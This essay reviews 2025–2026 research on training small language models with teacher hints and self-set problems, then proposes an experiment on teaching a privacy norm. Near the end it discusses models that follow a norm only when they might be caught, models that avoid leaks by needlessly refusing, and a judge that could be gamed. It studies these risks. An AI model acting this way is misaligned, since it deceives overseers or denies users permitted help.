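A hint can also do too much of the student's work. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to help train small Qwen3.5 models on questions about images. They named their method, ZPPO, after Vygotsky's zone. When a student failed more than half its attempts at a question, it could get the question again with two worked answers, a correct one from the teacher and a wrong one of its own. The student was told in the prompt that one was right and one wrong, but not which. It could also get several of its own wrong answers, labelled as wrong.

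The comparison students also saw hard questions repeatedly, but without any of these additions. The table gives average scores on 16 tests with images and 10 with text only, all taken without help.

| Student | Test | Before training | Repeated questions only | ZPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | Images | 41.0 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| 0.8 billion parameters | Text | 25.2 | 28.7 | 33.1 |
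| 2 billion parameters | Images | 56.8 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| 2 billion parameters | Text | 45.3 | 47.4 | 50.4 |

ZPPO also helped with questions that the student had always failed. When given such questions again, the 2-billion-parameter student eventually solved 28 per cent of them at least half the time without help, compared with 4 per cent for the student that only repeated them. For the next-hardest questions, the figures were 54 and 14 per cent.

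Lee and colleagues also tried showing this student only the teacher's correct answer, much as a parent might finish a child's puzzle. During training, its success rate with the answer in view rose from 88 to 95 per cent, but it copied the answer in 87 per cent of attempts. Without help, it then scored 57.6 on the image tests, below the 59.2 of the student trained without the teacher's answers. When shown the unlabelled pair instead, the student copied only 14 per cent of the time and scored 60.8 without help.

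*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for this problem:

success without the hint ≥ success with the hint × e^(−ρ)

Here ρ measures how much the correct attempts relied on the hint, by comparing how probable they are with and without it. Suppose a hint produces 50 per cent success. If ρ is 0.2, the model must already succeed at least 41 per cent of the time without the hint. If ρ is 3, that minimum falls to 2.5 per cent. Two hints can therefore produce the same success rate during training but leave the model with very different abilities afterwards.

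Fading the hints also helps, though perhaps only a little. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), models whose hints were gradually withdrawn during training averaged 62.6 per cent on tests without hints, compared with 60.8 per cent for models whose hints stayed the same throughout.

In ZPPO, the two smallest students gained more with a 27-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller teacher, ZPPO did little better than showing students only their own wrong answers. The stronger teacher could solve more of the questions that the students failed, so it more often gave them a correct answer to compare with their own.

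The teacher model marked free-form answers in every version of the training, so even the students without the teacher's answers had some guidance. The experiment therefore measures what worked answers add for a student that already has a reliable external regulator.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *STRETCH the Boundaries*, Yu, Lee and Feng use one model for both roles. The model writes problems and tries to solve them, and its reward for writing a problem is highest when it solves that problem half the time. The tasks included operations research, such as writing a program to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints.

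After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.6 per cent of one set of these problems, up from 31.6 per cent. Two earlier methods that also train models on self-generated problems reached 60.1 and 61.7 per cent. The model solved 56.7 per cent when the training instead targeted problems that it solved 80 per cent of the time, and 50.5 per cent when the target was 20 per cent.

In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini set the problems. The student improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the model that set its own problems kept improving. This suggests that a problem-setter's ability to adapt to the student's progress can matter more than its general capability. It doesn't show that outside teachers are worse, because GPT-4o-mini had not been trained to choose problems for this student.

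The model still relied on a program to run its code and on GPT-4o-mini to help judge the answers. In a second task, haggling over prices, GPT-4o-mini both played the seller and judged the result, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini responds well to. STRETCH is good evidence that a model can arrange its own progression without a tutor, as long as something else can check whether it has succeeded.

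### Habits from before the training

Models also differ in how much they gain from the same practice. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved about 30 per cent.

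Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama, and more often set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as those with correct ones, but Llama scored about 30 to 35 per cent when the reasoning in the examples was blank or filled with placeholders. Llama seems to have needed the habits of checking and backtracking before it could learn from the verifier's scores which attempts worked.

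Prior exposure to the habits explains this result better than prior guidance does. The examples were not responses to Llama's own mistakes. In another version, Gandhi and colleagues replaced them with ordinary web pages about maths, selected because they contained the habits. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of these pages, Llama again matched Qwen. The same amount of maths text without the habits helped little.

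However, a larger, more capable Qwen model had picked out the pages Llama saw and rewritten them as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama's exposure to them was therefore not accidental, even though the larger model never commented on Llama's work. The evidence is also limited to two small models and a single game.

One change during Qwen's training resembles private speech going silent. Early on, the model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until it found the answer. But it still wrote out the attempts, and training may simply have removed remarks that no longer affected the score. The researchers did not test whether the model still made the same judgments silently.

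### Whether the teacher's guidance became the student's own

A student may do better alone after being taught without having internalized its teacher's guidance. The hints may have produced some successes for reinforcement learning to strengthen. On this explanation, a student that heard about the microwave learned to use it but retained nothing like the teacher's voice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics covers learning with hints, but not how that learning carries over to work without them.

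Scores can't show what a stronger teacher adds because, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UCO*, a paper on training models to be better tutors, a correct answer doesn't reveal whether the student understood or just repeated what the tutor had given away. Researchers could look for the teacher's distinctive questions in the student's unaided reasoning, then delete them and see whether the answers get worse. If the student stopped using the lamp when "Have I used the lamp?" was deleted, the question would be serving some of the function that Vygotsky attributed to private speech.

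*AutoMaster* (2026) comes a little closer to internalization. Its teacher is the same model as the student, but with written instructions for the task. Students learned from the teacher's demonstrations and then worked without the instructions. They did better if they had been able to see the instructions during training, perhaps because they could connect what the teacher did with the reason for doing it. Constitutional AI, by contrast, removed both the principles and the critiques from its assistant's training examples.

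### An experiment on values

These experiments use maths, games and programs, where a verifier can score an unaided attempt, and most of their hints are about how to solve a problem. We can't infer from them whether a stronger teacher would help a model judge what is harmful or unfair.

*The Culture Within* (2026) describes a related method for teaching cultural norms. A teacher model receives a documented norm and a reference answer, then writes the answers that a student model learns to give. But the teacher doesn't respond to the student's own mistakes or gradually withdraw its help.

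A fuller test could use an assistant that handles email and should share private information only with people who have a good reason to know it. A panel would judge several thousand invented cases, and the researchers would keep some for the final test. They would then train four copies of one model, giving each the written norm, rewards based on the panel's judgments, and the same amount of text and practice.

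| Copy | What else it gets |
|---|---|
| Self-critical | Its own critiques of its answers |
| Guided | A stronger model's comments on its answers, fewer as it improves |
| Overhearing | The same comments, made to the guided copy |
| Informed | The stronger model's reasons for the norm, with no comments on answers |

All four copies would then work alone on new cases. If the guided copy did better than the overhearing one, comments on a model's own mistakes would add something beyond exposure to good criticism. If those two did equally well and both beat the self-critical copy, that exposure would be enough. The researchers should count needless refusals as well as leaks, because a model could avoid every leak by never sharing anything.

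The final test should include situations unlike those in training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that beliefs that models learned from examples still affected them in other roles, but only 44 to 88 per cent as strongly. An assistant that protects secrets in email might therefore be less careful with them when it writes a report.

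Some test cases should also suggest to the model that nobody will check its output. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training can penalise only violations that someone notices, so a model that follows a norm only when it might be caught breaking it can earn at least as much reward as one that always follows it. A stronger teacher would notice more violations, but not all of them. The test would be imperfect, because a model might still infer that researchers were checking.

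To test whether the guidance had passed to the student, the researchers could randomly assign several guided copies to one of two teachers. One teacher would keep asking "Who would mind?" and the other "Who needs to know?" One of them would also have a deliberate flaw, such as treating people's debts as public information. If its students later revealed debts more often than the other teacher's students, that would show they had learned their standard from the teacher, including its mistake.
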